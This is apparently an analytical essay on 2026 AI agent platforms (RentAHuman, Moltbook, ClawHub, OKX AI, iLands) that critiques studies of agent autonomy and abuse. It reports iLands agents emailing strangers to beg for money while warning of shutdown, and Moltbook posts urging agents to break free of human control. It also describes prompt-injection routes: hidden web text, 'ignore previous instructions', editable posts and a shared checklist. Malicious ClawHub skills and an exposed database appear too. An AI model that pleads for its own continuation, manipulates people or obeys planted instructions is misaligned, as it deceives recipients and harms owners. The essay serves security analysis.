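The 2020 figures come from Yeung and colleagues, and the older account price is for a phone-verified Gmail account. The categories do not match exactly, and 2.6 per cent of RentAHuman's listings is only eight jobs, but the numbers do not suggest that a site built for agents attracted an unusual amount of abuse.

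The differences among older sites were much larger. Yeung and colleagues cite research that found 41 per cent of jobs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk were abusive in 2010 and 12 per cent a year later, compared with 70 to 95 per cent on four smaller American sites. Since people posted jobs on all of these sites, the operator's rules and customers probably matter more than whether software can post jobs.

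Posters on RentAHuman also offered around 40 times the 2011 price for both accounts and followers, far more than inflation can explain. Some wanted only workers in the United States, who cost more. Others may not have known the going rate, or may never have intended to pay. On Freelancer.com, a buyer paid a $5 deposit to post a job and got it back after choosing a worker. With a deposit like this, posters would lose money if they collected free work from applicants and hired none of them.

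At least 46 per cent of jobs on Freelancer.com, the older site, led to a hire, compared with about one in six RentAHuman listings, although many of the RentAHuman listings were only days old. On the three small sites, Yeung and colleagues counted over 93,000 completed tasks in a month, for which workers earned an estimated $13,000.

Mehta and Deshkumar point out that RentAHuman is on the open web, so a poster needs no contacts in criminal forums. Its predecessors were also on the open web. iTnews' *Freelancer.com posts* described a user who advertised on that site around 2010 for someone to write software for hijacking computers. Comparitech found hundreds of accounts for the freelance site Upwork openly on sale at an average of more than $1,300, so there was already a market for impersonating freelancers.

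They also expect paid human followers to be impossible to tell from genuine ones. Motoyama and colleagues tested something close to this when they hired ten workers to supply about a thousand followers each. Only one seemed to deliver real people. The others mostly used fake accounts, and some batches had up to half their followers in common. A buyer who hires humans to avoid detection may therefore be paying for bots.

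RentAHuman lets a program handle more of the process than Freelancer.com did. Motoyama and colleagues describe Freelancer.com's API as a way to look up past jobs and users. On RentAHuman, a program can post the job, choose the worker and collect the result. This could save someone running a large fraud a lot of labour, though the site had too few completed jobs in its first two weeks for the saving to matter much.

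If easier access for software encouraged abuse, programmatic channels should account for a larger share of abusive listings than of all listings. They account for a third of all listings and at least 17 of the 35 abusive ones, but nine of those 17 are the calls to the library, the glacier and the cold drink. Without these nine, programmatic channels account for at least 8 of 26 abusive listings, which is close to their share of all listings. The true number is somewhat higher, because some of the account fraud also came through the API, but Mehta and Deshkumar do not give a count.

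The larger change is that an agent's owner could become an employer by accident. If the agent has a hiring tool and a funded wallet, an attacker might be able to make it hire a stranger by hiding a sentence in a web page, which nobody could do to a Freelancer.com customer. The owner might not learn of the job until the worker arrived.

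## What agents did on Moltbook, and how much of it was theirs

A RentAHuman listing seldom shows whether the agent or its owner wanted the job done. It is similarly hard to tell whether a Moltbook post was the agent's idea or its owner's, but Moltbook has far more text, and people made much bolder claims about it. In the forum's first days, Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity."

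Matt Schlicht made Moltbook in a weekend by prompting an AI to write the code, and launched it with Ben Parr. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, comment on one another's posts and vote them up or down. By 31 January, three days after the launch, they were publishing nearly 43,000 posts a day in more than 2,200 submolts, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026). Some posts claimed consciousness, some promoted cryptocurrencies, and others proposed a private language for machines. A manifesto called for a "total purge" of humanity. A religion called Crustafarianism had five tenets, a lobster god called Lorb, and a doctrine that an agent's memory survives in backups of its personality file.

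### Words about markets

In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) give the most ambitious early account of agents' activity on Moltbook. They used a public archive of 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments by 27,269 agents, covering the nine days from 28 January to 5 February. They conclude that agents spontaneously developed governance, economies, tribal identities and organised religion within three to five days. They report that agents mostly introduced themselves on the first two days, turned to governance and economics on the next two, and had a "stable society" from the fifth day on.

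The evidence for these institutions is a keyword count. Zhang and colleagues searched the posts and comments for terms related to ten themes, and found 99,952 mentions of governance, 99,379 of the economy, 81,219 of cooperation and 19,988 of religion. A post that complains about markets adds to the economy count just as a sale would. To show that agents traded, a researcher would need to find an offer, an acceptance, a payment and a delivery. Zhang and Shang applied criteria like these in their energy experiment.

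Keywords can also match by accident. More than half of all posts (55.5 per cent) contained a word that Zhang and colleagues associated with cryptocurrency, but they acknowledge that one of those words, "MOLT", is also part of the site's name. The clearest financial activity they found was a short block of code for creating a token called CLAW. The identical block appeared 2,411 times under 136 agent names. They reasonably treat this as one coordinated operation, and it did not require agents to deal with one another.

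Most of the communities were short-lived. The median submolt with any posts was active for 1.8 hours, and an automated account called AmeliaBot had reserved about 30 per cent of them. Crustafarianism's community had 51 subscribers and 153 posts, or about one post in every 900. A few owners or agents sharing a running joke could have produced that much activity, and calling it an "organised religion" overstates it.

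Zhang and colleagues also found 21 times as many pro-human posts as anti-human ones. This counters the impression left by headlines about the manifesto, but it may be weak evidence of the agents' attitudes. Moltbook's skill file suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with that day, so the site itself was prompting friendly posts about owners.

### Votes and attacks

The scores of the most popular posts in the archive can't come from one vote per agent. The top post, "NUCLEAR WAR", scored 730,718, and the next three scored 730,708, 719,000 and 585,886. Each of the 27,269 agents in the archive would have had to vote for the top post about 27 times to produce its score. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million members at the time, but no more than 10,037 agents were active in any 24 hours.

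Another post in the archive suggests how someone could have produced them. An account called CircuitDreamer described a flaw in the voting system and included a program that exploited it by sending 50 votes at once. Three of the four top posts came from SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan. Li identifies these accounts and a fourth, WinWard, as a bot farm, a set of accounts that somebody runs by script to flood a site. The four accounts wrote nearly a third of the comments in Li's first dataset, almost all on 5 February. When two of them commented on the same post, the second typically followed the first within 12 seconds. Li attributes all four to one person, but his revised analysis found their comments more varied than usual, which could also mean that several people ran them.

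The false scores affect one of the main safety findings in *Agents in the Wild*. Zhang and colleagues report that attack posts had a mean score of 309, six times the mean of 51 for ordinary posts, and conclude that the site rewards attacks. Their other averages imply about 5,600 attack posts with a combined score of roughly 1.7 million. The paper describes all four top posts as social engineering, but their scores total 2.8 million, so at most two can have been counted as attack posts. If two were, removing them would lower the attack posts' average to between about 50 and 77, so the sixfold difference may come almost entirely from two posts with impossible scores.

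The attack counts also come from pattern matching. Zhang and colleagues flagged 15,915 attacks and sorted them by type:

| Type | Share of flagged attacks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| API injection | 61.5% | 9,800 |
| Social engineering | 31.9% | 5,100 |
| Prompt injection | 3.7% | 600 |
| Four other types | 2.9% | 500 |

Zhang and colleagues give no example of API injection, the largest type. Most of what they count as social engineering is posts urging agents to free themselves from human control. Their percentages measure how often each type appeared, not how often it worked, so they don't support the claim that social engineering "far outperforms" prompt injection. The count of prompt injections is also doubtful. Their main example is CircuitDreamer's voting exploit, which relied on an ordinary software flaw. A separate scan in the same paper found 5,105 attempts to manipulate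 agents, including phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", a textbook prompt injection.

They also classified the replies to attack posts. About 17 per cent discussed the post as philosophy, 7.5 per cent warned about it or reported it, and 4.9 per cent complied. But a comment agreeing with a manifesto doesn't show that the agent did anything else. One poster tested compliance more directly by hiding an instruction to reply with the word "PINEAPPLE" and a username. Counting those replies would have measured how many agents obeyed the hidden text, but Zhang and colleagues do not report the result.

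Leaked API keys show the risk to owners more clearly. Posts and comments by 101 agents contained 572 strings that looked like API keys, at least one of them in Anthropic's format. Some may have been examples or fakes, but anyone who sees a real key can use the service at the key owner's expense.

### Timing as a clue

None of these counts separates what agents did by themselves from what their owners told them to do. Li, of Tsinghua University's School of Economics and Management, tried to separate the two using the times of posts. An agent left to itself should post fairly regularly because of OpenClaw's heartbeat and the four-hour interval in Moltbook's skill. A person can tell an agent to post at any time, which makes the gaps between posts uneven.

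Li measures unevenness with the coefficient of variation (CoV):

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / mean gap

The standard deviation measures how far the gaps typically lie from their mean. Dividing by the mean allows a comparison between agents that post hourly and agents that post daily. Here are two invented agents that each post six times in 20 hours:

| Agent | Gaps in hours | Mean | Standard deviation | CoV |
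|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 4, 5, 4, 3, 4 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Irregular | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 17, 1 | 4 | 6.5 | 1.6 |

Li classifies an agent as leaning autonomous if its CoV is below 0.5, leaning human if it is above 1, and unclear if it is in between. By these limits, the first agent looks autonomous and the second human-directed.

He published a first version on 7 February 2026 and a revision five days later that used more data and a higher minimum number of posts.

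| | 7 February | 12 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 91,792 | 226,938 |
| Posts needed to classify an agent | 3 | 5 |
| Agents classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Leaning autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Unclear | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Leaning human | 36.8% | 54.8% |

With five more days of data, a fairly even split became a majority of human-leaning agents. In the first version, threads started by autonomous-leaning agents drew more comments (24.8 on average, compared with 21.8), and Li suggested that agents might prefer one another's work. The revision reversed the comment result, with threads started by human-leaning agents drawing more (24.3, compared with 14.7). In both versions, most agents had posted too rarely to classify (82 per cent in the revision).

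An agent's posts can be unevenly timed without human prompting, because agents don't have to post at every heartbeat. Suppose an agent posts with probability q at each heartbeat, independently of what it did before. The CoV of the gaps between its posts is then √(1 − q). If it posts at half its heartbeats, the CoV is about 0.71, and Li's method classifies it as unclear even though no human prompted it. It has to post at more than three-quarters of its heartbeats to be classified as autonomous.

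CoV can also misclassify human-written posts as autonomous. If an owner writes an entire advertisement and has software post it every four hours, the CoV would be near zero.

Zhang and colleagues similarly take the peak in activity during North American and European business hours as indirect evidence that people were running most agents interactively. But some owners may also have limited the heartbeat to those hours, and an agent on a laptop stops when its owner closes the lid, which could produce the same pattern.

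Li reasoned sensibly in his first version that if the timing measure were only picking up noise, it should have no systematic relationship with what agents posted or who owned them. He found that irregular agents were more promotional and that their owners' accounts on X were more likely to have no followers (28.5 per cent for the most irregular group, 18.3 per cent for the most regular). Both relationships disappeared in the revised version. By his earlier test, this counts against the method. Li now argues that timing, content and ownership capture different aspects of human influence, which may be true. His revised content measure was also cruder, because it relied on keywords instead of a language model's ratings.

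### The shutdown

The main remaining support is what Li calls a natural experiment. Moltbook, where about 17,000 owners had 1.5 million agents, went offline after security researchers found its database exposed. When it came back on 3 February, every agent needed a new login token, which its owner had to install. Li reasons that people who were actively using their agents would notice this first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent of agents overall.

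An early return suggests an attentive owner, but not necessarily one who was choosing the posts. An owner who left the agent entirely to its heartbeat would also have to install the token.

A more serious problem is that the shutdown may have distorted Li's CoV figures. Suppose an agent posts every four hours, except for one 48-hour gap caused by the shutdown. Over ten normal gaps and the long one, the mean is 8 hours, the standard deviation is 12.6 hours and the CoV is 1.6, so Li's method would class the agent as human-leaning despite its regular schedule. Even if it kept to that schedule for the rest of the two weeks he studied, the shutdown alone would keep its CoV at about 1.1. Li's description of the calculation doesn't mention removing the shutdown. If he left it in, agents that posted both before the shutdown and soon after it would look irregular whether or not they posted on a schedule,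 and the 87.7 per cent would be partly an artefact.

His other figures fit this suspicion. When he calculated the measure separately for short periods, 47.9 per cent of agents looked autonomous in the days after the restart and 39.3 per cent in the following days, compared with 15.3 per cent over the full two weeks. He explains the 47.9 per cent by saying that heartbeat-driven agents needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before human operators did, which contradicts his main finding that human-operated agents came back first.

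The dates are inconsistent as well. Li says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in his methods section are 68 hours apart. With either length, the site was down throughout 2 February, yet he counts 101 comments from the bot farm on that day. He could resolve much of this by recalculating the measure with the shutdown excluded.

### Where the famous posts came from

Li also traced six stories that had attracted attention outside the forum. For each, he found the first post that contained certain keywords and classified its author. In the first version of his paper, the claims of consciousness, Crustafarianism and the cryptocurrency promotion led to agents with irregular timing. The author of the first anti-human post had an inconclusive CoV of 0.88. The first agents to write about "my human" and about a secret language had posted too little to classify.

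He emphasises that no story began with a clearly autonomous agent, but he could classify only four authors. If 26.5 per cent of agents lean autonomous, as in the first version, four random agents would include none of them about 29 per cent of the time. With the revised figure of 15.3 per cent, that would happen about half the time. So one would often find none even if the type of agent made no difference.

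Timing still identifies only three of the six stories as human-driven, but the revision adds a fourth, the anti-human posts, which fell from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent of all posts after the restart. Li takes the drop as a sign that people had been keeping the topic going. However, phrases such as "my human" also fell by nearly three-quarters, more than Crustafarianism or the consciousness posts did, and he attributes that fall to a disruption in the site's own suggestions. Since he explains similar declines in two different ways, a decline alone can't identify the cause.

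His reading of the posts is even weaker. He considers the first consciousness post, about error correction in quantum computing and neuroscience, too sophisticated for an untrained system and more consistent with careful human writing. But any leading language model of early 2026 could have written it, whether or not someone asked it to.

Better evidence of human involvement comes from Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk. According to Li, Stewart found that several of the most widely shared screenshots traced back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on Moltbook. This shows that people faked or promoted some of the famous material, but neither it nor the timing method establishes who started the religion.

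### Much posting, little exchange

The early studies agree more on how the agents interacted. In Zhang and colleagues' archive, nearly 89 per cent of comments replied to a post, about 11 per cent replied to another comment, and fewer than one in a thousand were nested deeper in a thread. More than half of the posts received no comments. Half of the comments were exact copies of a template, and one template appeared 10,637 times.

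Few agents answered each other. When one agent replied to another, the other also replied to it at some point in 4.1 per cent of cases. Li's figure is lower, at 1.1 per cent, probably in part because he counted only comments on another agent's posts. If agent A commented on agent B's post and B answered underneath, he still counted the contact as one-way. He compares the result with 20 to 30 per cent in human social networks, but a forum where people comment on strangers' posts would be a fairer comparison. The bot farm also distorts these numbers, since its four accounts wrote about 28 per cent of the comments in Zhang and colleagues' data.

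In the paper's table, the quarter of agents that used the most identity language dealt with 22 others on average. That is fewer than the 35 for the next quarter, but more than the 18 for the agents that used the least. The paper's claim that the agents that discuss consciousness most interact least is therefore incorrect.

Successful joint work seems to have been rare too. Yee and Sharma's *Molt Dynamics* (2026) reports a 6.7 per cent success rate on cooperative tasks. Yee and Sharma also documented the lobster religion and threads criticising human operators, according to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026). The two findings are compatible, because writing about a shared faith takes much less coordination than finishing a task together.

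*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) finds almost no sign that agents learned from one another. Votes and comments did not lead agents to change what they wrote, direct exchanges did not make two agents more alike, and no account had a lasting influence over the rest. This isn't surprising, because posting on a forum doesn't retrain the language model. An agent can carry a lesson forward only if the software saves it in a memory file and loads it later.

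*MoltNet*, another study from February, suggests the opposite. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), a later study with a larger dataset, cites this work by Feng and colleagues as finding that agents drift away from their assigned roles, and describes a shift towards the kinds of post that receive upvotes. The disagreement matters for security because an attacker who can buy or forge votes could steer agents that respond to votes. Neither result settles the question, since the site's most upvoted posts had impossible scores, and an owner who reads the rankings and rewrites the agent's instructions would produce the same shift as an agent that learns by itself.

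### Moltbook after February

Meta announced on 10 March that it had agreed to buy Moltbook but did not disclose the price. Hindustan Times' *Meta Platforms to acquire AI social network Moltbook for Agentic AI chops* reported that Moltbook's team would join Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's advanced AI division. Existing users could stay for the time being.

The forum is still running, but a few accounts now write a much larger share of the posts. Exame collected 24,538 posts and 74,599 comments on 1 October. The ten busiest accounts wrote 52 per cent of the posts in its sample from June to September, compared with 6 per cent for the ten busiest in the early viral phase. The site listed more than 33,000 communities, but 80 per cent of the recent posts were in one called "general".

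| Share of sampled posts that mention | Viral phase | June to September |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness and existence | 5.4% | 1.1% |
| Crustafarianism | 16.7% | 0.7% |
| Building and running agents | 15.7% | 27.6% |
| Security and permissions | 6.8% | 13.8% |

The early figure for Crustafarianism is hard to reconcile with Li's figure of 0.51 per cent of posts before the shutdown. The two counts probably used different search terms and samples, so the direction of change is more reliable than the size. The most upvoted posts in September included discussions of tool calls that stay in a queue after losing their authorisation, and of whether approvals should expire, both practical problems for anyone who runs an agent. The exchange of technical advice that Willison noticed in January may therefore have outlasted the religion, although a few prolific accounts now write much of what appears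 on the site.

Some of those accounts post too often for a heartbeat to explain. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one that published 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes. The researchers did not check whether the accounts they studied were non-human. Moltbook now recommends that agents return every 30 minutes, which would make Li's method harder to use, because an agent that posted at every visit for 16 hours a day and stopped overnight would have a CoV of about 1.8 and look strongly human-directed.

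*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026), the largest later study, found that an agent's posts grew more alike over time, which revises the picture of a forum where agents hardly change. The study covers 13.5 million posts and comments up to 15 June. It converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures the distance between texts. Identical texts score 0, and two unrelated Reddit posts score about 0.89. Within a week, a typical Reddit user's posts were 0.79 apart, compared with 0.49 for an agent on Moltbook. Over an agent's first four weeks, that distance shrank by 0.013 a week.

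Agents became more repetitive as they aged, but the evidence that they also became more like one another is much weaker. Among 2,612 agents that Lai and colleagues followed for at least four weeks, 65 per cent narrowed their own range, but only 45 per cent moved closer to their peers. This does not necessarily contradict the February finding of no mutual learning, because an agent can become repetitive without being influenced by others.

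Unlike the February studies, Lai and colleagues also questioned the owners, interviewing 11 and surveying 53. Nearly all of those surveyed had changed their agent's setup, and about two-thirds did so at least once a week. Most had supplied material of their own or written a persona. One owner ran his agent for promotion and didn't much mind what it said as long as it earned votes and avoided the spam filter. When he passed on the researchers' questions, the agent answered, "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine." Another owner had his agent write about food affordability, noticed that it kept responding to the same things, and widened its brief to finance.

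An agent's description of itself is poor evidence, since its owner's instructions shape that too, but the owners gave similar accounts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reaches much the same view from the configuration files, where owners set an agent's beliefs, topics and posting rules. It compares the agents to programmable personas. For many agents, then, posts were the work of both a person and a machine, because the owner chose the subject and the agent's character and the model chose the words.

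It is unclear how common this arrangement is. All 11 interviewees were men, most worked in technology, and Lai and colleagues deliberately surveyed owners of unusually distinctive agents. Owners who never intervene in what their agents do and people running bot farms would be less likely to answer. Moltbook does not record whether a person drafted or edited a post.

Meta's acquisition of Moltbook may make agents' posts a little easier to trace to their owners. Meta executive Vishal Shah described Moltbook as a registry "where agents are verified and tethered to human owners", according to The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions*. With a working registry, a victim could find out whose agent had posted a scam, but not whether the owner had told the agent to post it.

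## Add-on registries, agent job boards and agents that pay their own way

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) collected 971,325 links that agents posted on Moltbook in the forum's first six weeks. Nearly half of them, 469,664, led to ClawHub, the public registry of OpenClaw skills. The paper treats ClawHub as part of Moltbook's infrastructure, but ClawHub is an extension of the OpenClaw project (The Hacker News, 2026). About 80 per cent of the links were in comments, and Zerhoudi and colleagues think automated spam is the most likely explanation. An agent that follows a link to ClawHub may install a stranger's software on its owner's computer.

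ClawHub is a planned service, provided by OpenClaw's developers, but within weeks criminals were using it in ways the developers had not planned.

### From a stranger's upload to an owner's passwords

Someone can attack an agent's owner through ClawHub without contacting them. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish skills there, according to VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*. The attacker uploads a skill that promises something useful, such as summaries of YouTube videos. An owner finds and installs it, or an agent with permission to search the registry does.

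The skill can do harm through its text or its code. Its instructions may falsely list another program as a requirement, and an agent or owner who follows them will download malware. Or the skill may contain a harmful script that runs when the agent uses the skill. In both cases the malicious code runs with the owner's permissions. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a skill has the same authority as the agent itself. A malicious skill can therefore act through accounts the agent has already logged in to, without exploiting any bug.

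The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the start of February and found 341 malicious ones. Its report is written in the voice of Alex, an OpenClaw agent that belongs to the researcher Oren Yomtov, and says that Alex raised the concern and Yomtov agreed to investigate. Like a Moltbook post, this account is weak evidence that an agent acted on its own initiative. Yomtov checked every finding himself. The report does not explain how the two searched, so it is hard to judge how many malicious skills they missed.

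Koi attributes 335 of the 341 skills to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. These skills had professional-looking documentation that included a "prerequisites" section. Windows users were to download a password-protected archive; the password prevents antivirus software from scanning the contents. Mac users were to paste in a command that fetched Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals can rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, chat logs and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

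Many of the names consist of an ordinary phrase and five random characters, such as "auto-updater-161ks", so a script probably generated them. The figure of 335 is therefore the number of uploads, not the number of attackers. Koi's totals for each theme add up to 345 instead of 335, but Koi also lists every skill by name, so other researchers can check the count.

The remaining six skills used different methods. Two searched the betting site Polymarket, and their search code looked genuine. But one line, about 180 lines into the code, gave an attacker control of the computer whenever the agent ran a search. A reviewer who read only the installation instructions would have missed it. Another skill, presented as a weather tool, copied the agent's configuration file and sent it to an outside address.

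### Later scans and what screening achieved

Other researchers got very different results. Bitdefender estimated that about 17 per cent of the skills it analysed were malicious, according to Unit 42. The survey *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) cites a study, ToxicSkills, that found far fewer. VPNCentral reports that the Chinese security company Antiy traced 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677 of them.

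| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, start of February | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Koi, 16 February | over 10,700 | 824 | under 8% |
| Bitdefender, early February | – | – | about 17% |
| ToxicSkills | 3,984 | 76 | 2% |
| Antiy, by 5 February | – | 1,184 | – |

These figures don't measure the same thing. ToxicSkills, for example, counted malicious payloads. Antiy may have included skills that ClawHub had already removed, which would explain why it had found more by 5 February than Koi had by 16 February. None of the counts shows how many owners lost anything. VPNCentral mentions thousands of downloads, but a download doesn't prove that anyone ran the malware.

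OpenClaw's first response was a way for users to report skills, which Steinberger added on 2 or 3 February, according to Secure Blink. Reporting helps later users, but only after somebody has noticed a problem. Koi sent ClawHub its list for removal and released Clawdex, a skill that checks other skills against Koi's database. Clawdex can recognise only the malicious skills that Koi has already flagged. By 16 February, Koi had also found malicious skills that posed as security scanners, so an owner who looked for protection on ClawHub could have installed malware instead.

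It is unclear how much this achieved. Between Koi's two counts, ClawHub gained at least 7,843 skills and Koi found 483 more malicious ones. At most about 6 per cent of the new skills were therefore known to be malicious, compared with 12 per cent of those in the first count. The share could have fallen because screening improved, because many honest developers joined, or because attackers learned to hide their code. According to VPNCentral, many malicious skills stayed online after the removals.

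### Moltbook's open database

Attackers on ClawHub had to get somebody to install a skill, but until the night of 31 January, anyone who found a fault in Moltbook's site could rewrite what agents were already reading there.

Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found the fault within minutes, while browsing the site as ordinary visitors. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the site kept its data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases. The code that every visitor's browser downloads contained a key to the database. This is normal with Supabase, because the key only identifies the site, and separate rules determine what each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone with the key could read and change everything in the database.

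The database held login tokens for about 1.5 million agents, roughly 35,000 email addresses, and 4,060 private conversations between agents. A few of those conversations contained working credentials for other services, including plaintext OpenAI API keys. An attacker with an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent.

Attackers could also edit any post without a token, which let them change what agents read. Wiz proved this by replacing the title and text of a live post. An attacker could have put a prompt injection in front of thousands of agents by editing a popular post. Okta's *Agents run amok* gives the example of an attacker who takes over a popular agent and uses it to promote a fraudulent cryptocurrency.

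Wiz reported the fault at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook closed the last hole less than three hours later, at 01:00. Posts remained editable after the first two repairs. Wiz does not describe any malicious use of the fault, but another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found it independently, so others may have too. Any tokens stolen before the repairs would still have worked, so Moltbook later made every owner install a new one.

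Wiz also warns that nobody can be sure of the forum's posts, votes and scores from the period when the database was open. Someone might have written the impossibly high scores on some early posts directly into the database, so the flaw in the voting system may not explain them.

The database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Gal Nagli, who led the work at Wiz, concluded that Moltbook "was largely humans operating fleets of bots" (Fortune, 2026). The numbers support only part of this conclusion. They show that registration was almost unlimited, and Wiz confirmed that a simple loop could create millions of accounts. But the average is a poor guide to how many agents a typical owner had. If a single address registered 500,000 agents, as one researcher estimated at the time, the average for everyone else falls to about 59. The ratio also doesn't show who decided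 what the agents posted.

### A file that agents reread

Moltbook's operators can influence agents more directly than someone who edits a post, because agents with its skill regularly fetch a checklist from the site and follow it. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked at what happened when the operators changed their instructions. They found 41 old copies of three instruction files in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, and identified six changes between 31 January and early March. For most of these changes, they compared forum activity in the week before with the week after.

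| Date | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Share of posts with a comment fell from 90% to 32% |
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first day | First-day actions fell by 88% |
| 14 February | Ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83% |
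| 25 February | Puzzle before a post appears; looser rules on following others | Posts rose by 160% |
| About 1 March | New checklist, with advice not to post merely because time has passed | Posts fell by 48% |

They conclude that hard limits change agents' behaviour immediately, while agents ignore advice until it becomes a step in the checklist. They write that "Agent behavior is downstream of three markdown files" (markdown is a simple text format).

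The evidence for this is weaker than the large percentages suggest, because no group of agents kept the old instructions for comparison. The limits on new agents allowed 20 comments on the first day, but the average number of actions other than posts fell from about 29 to 0.4, so something else must have discouraged new agents from commenting. Cryptocurrency posts fell by 83 per cent after the ban, but their published share of posts in that community only fell from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent, which implies that all posts there fell by about 80 per cent.

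The results of the March change contradict the distinction between limits and checklist steps. Posting fell by almost half after the checklist told agents not to post "just because it's been a while", even though this was advice rather than a limit. The same checklist made replying to comments on their own posts the agents' first priority, but the share of threads in which the original author took part stayed at about 13 per cent. Upvotes increased after they became an explicit step, but only from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent of comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues had only four days of data after this change, so a slower effect might not have appeared yet.

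The checklist is a security risk even if agents don't follow every step. Anyone who could edit it could, within about half an hour, send instructions to every agent that fetched it, and more than 120,000 accounts posted on Moltbook during the study. Wiz showed that outsiders could edit posts, but did not show that they could edit the checklist. There is still no evidence that anyone has carried out the takeover Willison feared.

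### Boards where agents hire agents

The cryptocurrency addresses posted on Moltbook are poor evidence that agents were paying one another. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 12,470 different Ethereum addresses and confirmed that 3,529 had been used for at least one transaction. In a sample of addresses, several of the transactions had taken place long before the Moltbook post.

Companies have since built payment systems for agents. On 11 June, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched Coinbase for Agents. SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026) describes it as a separate account for an agent. The agent can trade cryptocurrency and pay for services within spending limits set by its owner. These limits cap the loss if somebody hijacks the agent, but they won't stop a thief from taking small amounts.

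A rival exchange, OKX, opened a full marketplace on 30 June. According to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026), OKX AI has one section where developers list agents and their prices, and another where agents post tasks and hire other agents. The hiring agent pays only when it receives the result, in stablecoins (cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value). Amazon Web Services and the Ethereum Foundation are among the supporters. In its pitch, quoted in PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business*, OKX predicts a decade of one-person companies that earn over a million dollars a year.

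The Paypers reports that 50 early service providers took part in a closed trial. Like RentAHuman's sign-ups, this shows that sellers were interested, but not that agents were buying. The marketplace also records each agent's reputation on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. This may protect the record from tampering, but someone who owns both the buyer and the seller can still build a good reputation by having one hire the other. Payment on delivery is also risky because the hiring agent has to read the work before it pays, and the work could contain a hidden instruction to approve it.

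Some announcements are even weaker evidence. agnt8x (2026) issued a press release for a platform where companies can "find, hire, onboard, manage and orchestrate" agents, but the release doesn't describe any customers. DXRG (2026) announced a 21-day contest in which agents would trade a set of new cryptocurrency tokens until only one survived. The contest promotes a token and involves no task that one agent needs another to do.

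A much smaller project, build or die, has left better records. Each of its agents runs on a deposit of money and stops when the money runs out. *The Graveyard* (build or die, 2026) lists 66 agents that have stopped, with the last words of each. One had added a subscription form to its website and regretted never using the email list. Another spent 60 cycles writing the date to a file, reading it back and sleeping for five minutes. These records are reasonable evidence that agents ran on a budget, but not that they could earn the money to keep running.

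| Service | Evidence of use | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Thousands of skills and several outside scans | How many owners malicious skills harmed |
| build or die | Records of 66 stopped agents | Whether any earned money |
| OKX AI | 50 providers in a closed trial | How many jobs agents have completed |
| Coinbase for Agents | Product launch | How much agents spend without asking |
| agnt8x | Press release | Whether anyone has hired through it |
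| DX Terminal Pro (DXRG) | Press release for a token contest | Whether agents provide any service |

### Agents that must pay to keep running

iLands has left far more evidence than any of the job boards, because its agents email strangers. PawLogic, a start-up run by Kaixin Tang, launched it in late July 2026 as an app where people create agents that then live on a budget. According to Lider's *Kako ubiti AI agenta u manje od dva tjedna* (2026), 1,000 of the platform's tokens are worth about a dollar, and a new agent starts with between 3,000 and 10,000. It spends tokens whenever it thinks or produces a file. Lider's own agent, Lelo, started with 5,000 and chose to run on a cheap DeepSeek model, as many others do to make their money last.

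When an agent runs out, it becomes dormant but keeps its history and possessions, according to PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026). Yet some agents have asked for money as though they were about to die. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes emails to the news site Futurism from agents that begged for $20 and warned of being shut down. An agent called Yun wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 and that its advertised service had received no orders in 26 days. Its profile picture looked like a child, which Tangermann saw as an attempt to make readers feel guilty.

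Several other recipients have published similar emails. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), the freelance writer Ernie Smith reports receiving more than a dozen in three days, many offering to do his research for around $25. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists offers to check facts, describe surveillance footage and explain what an AI agent is. *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module* (Codega, 2026) describes an agent trying to advertise a five-page Dungeons & Dragons adventure.

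An agent called Wren offered to write 700 words for a local newspaper, The Long Island Advance, about the boundaries of Patchogue, a village in New York, for $75. The Swedish news site Dagens PS (2026) adds that on 29 September, Wren noted in its log that it had resources for five more days and had earned nothing.

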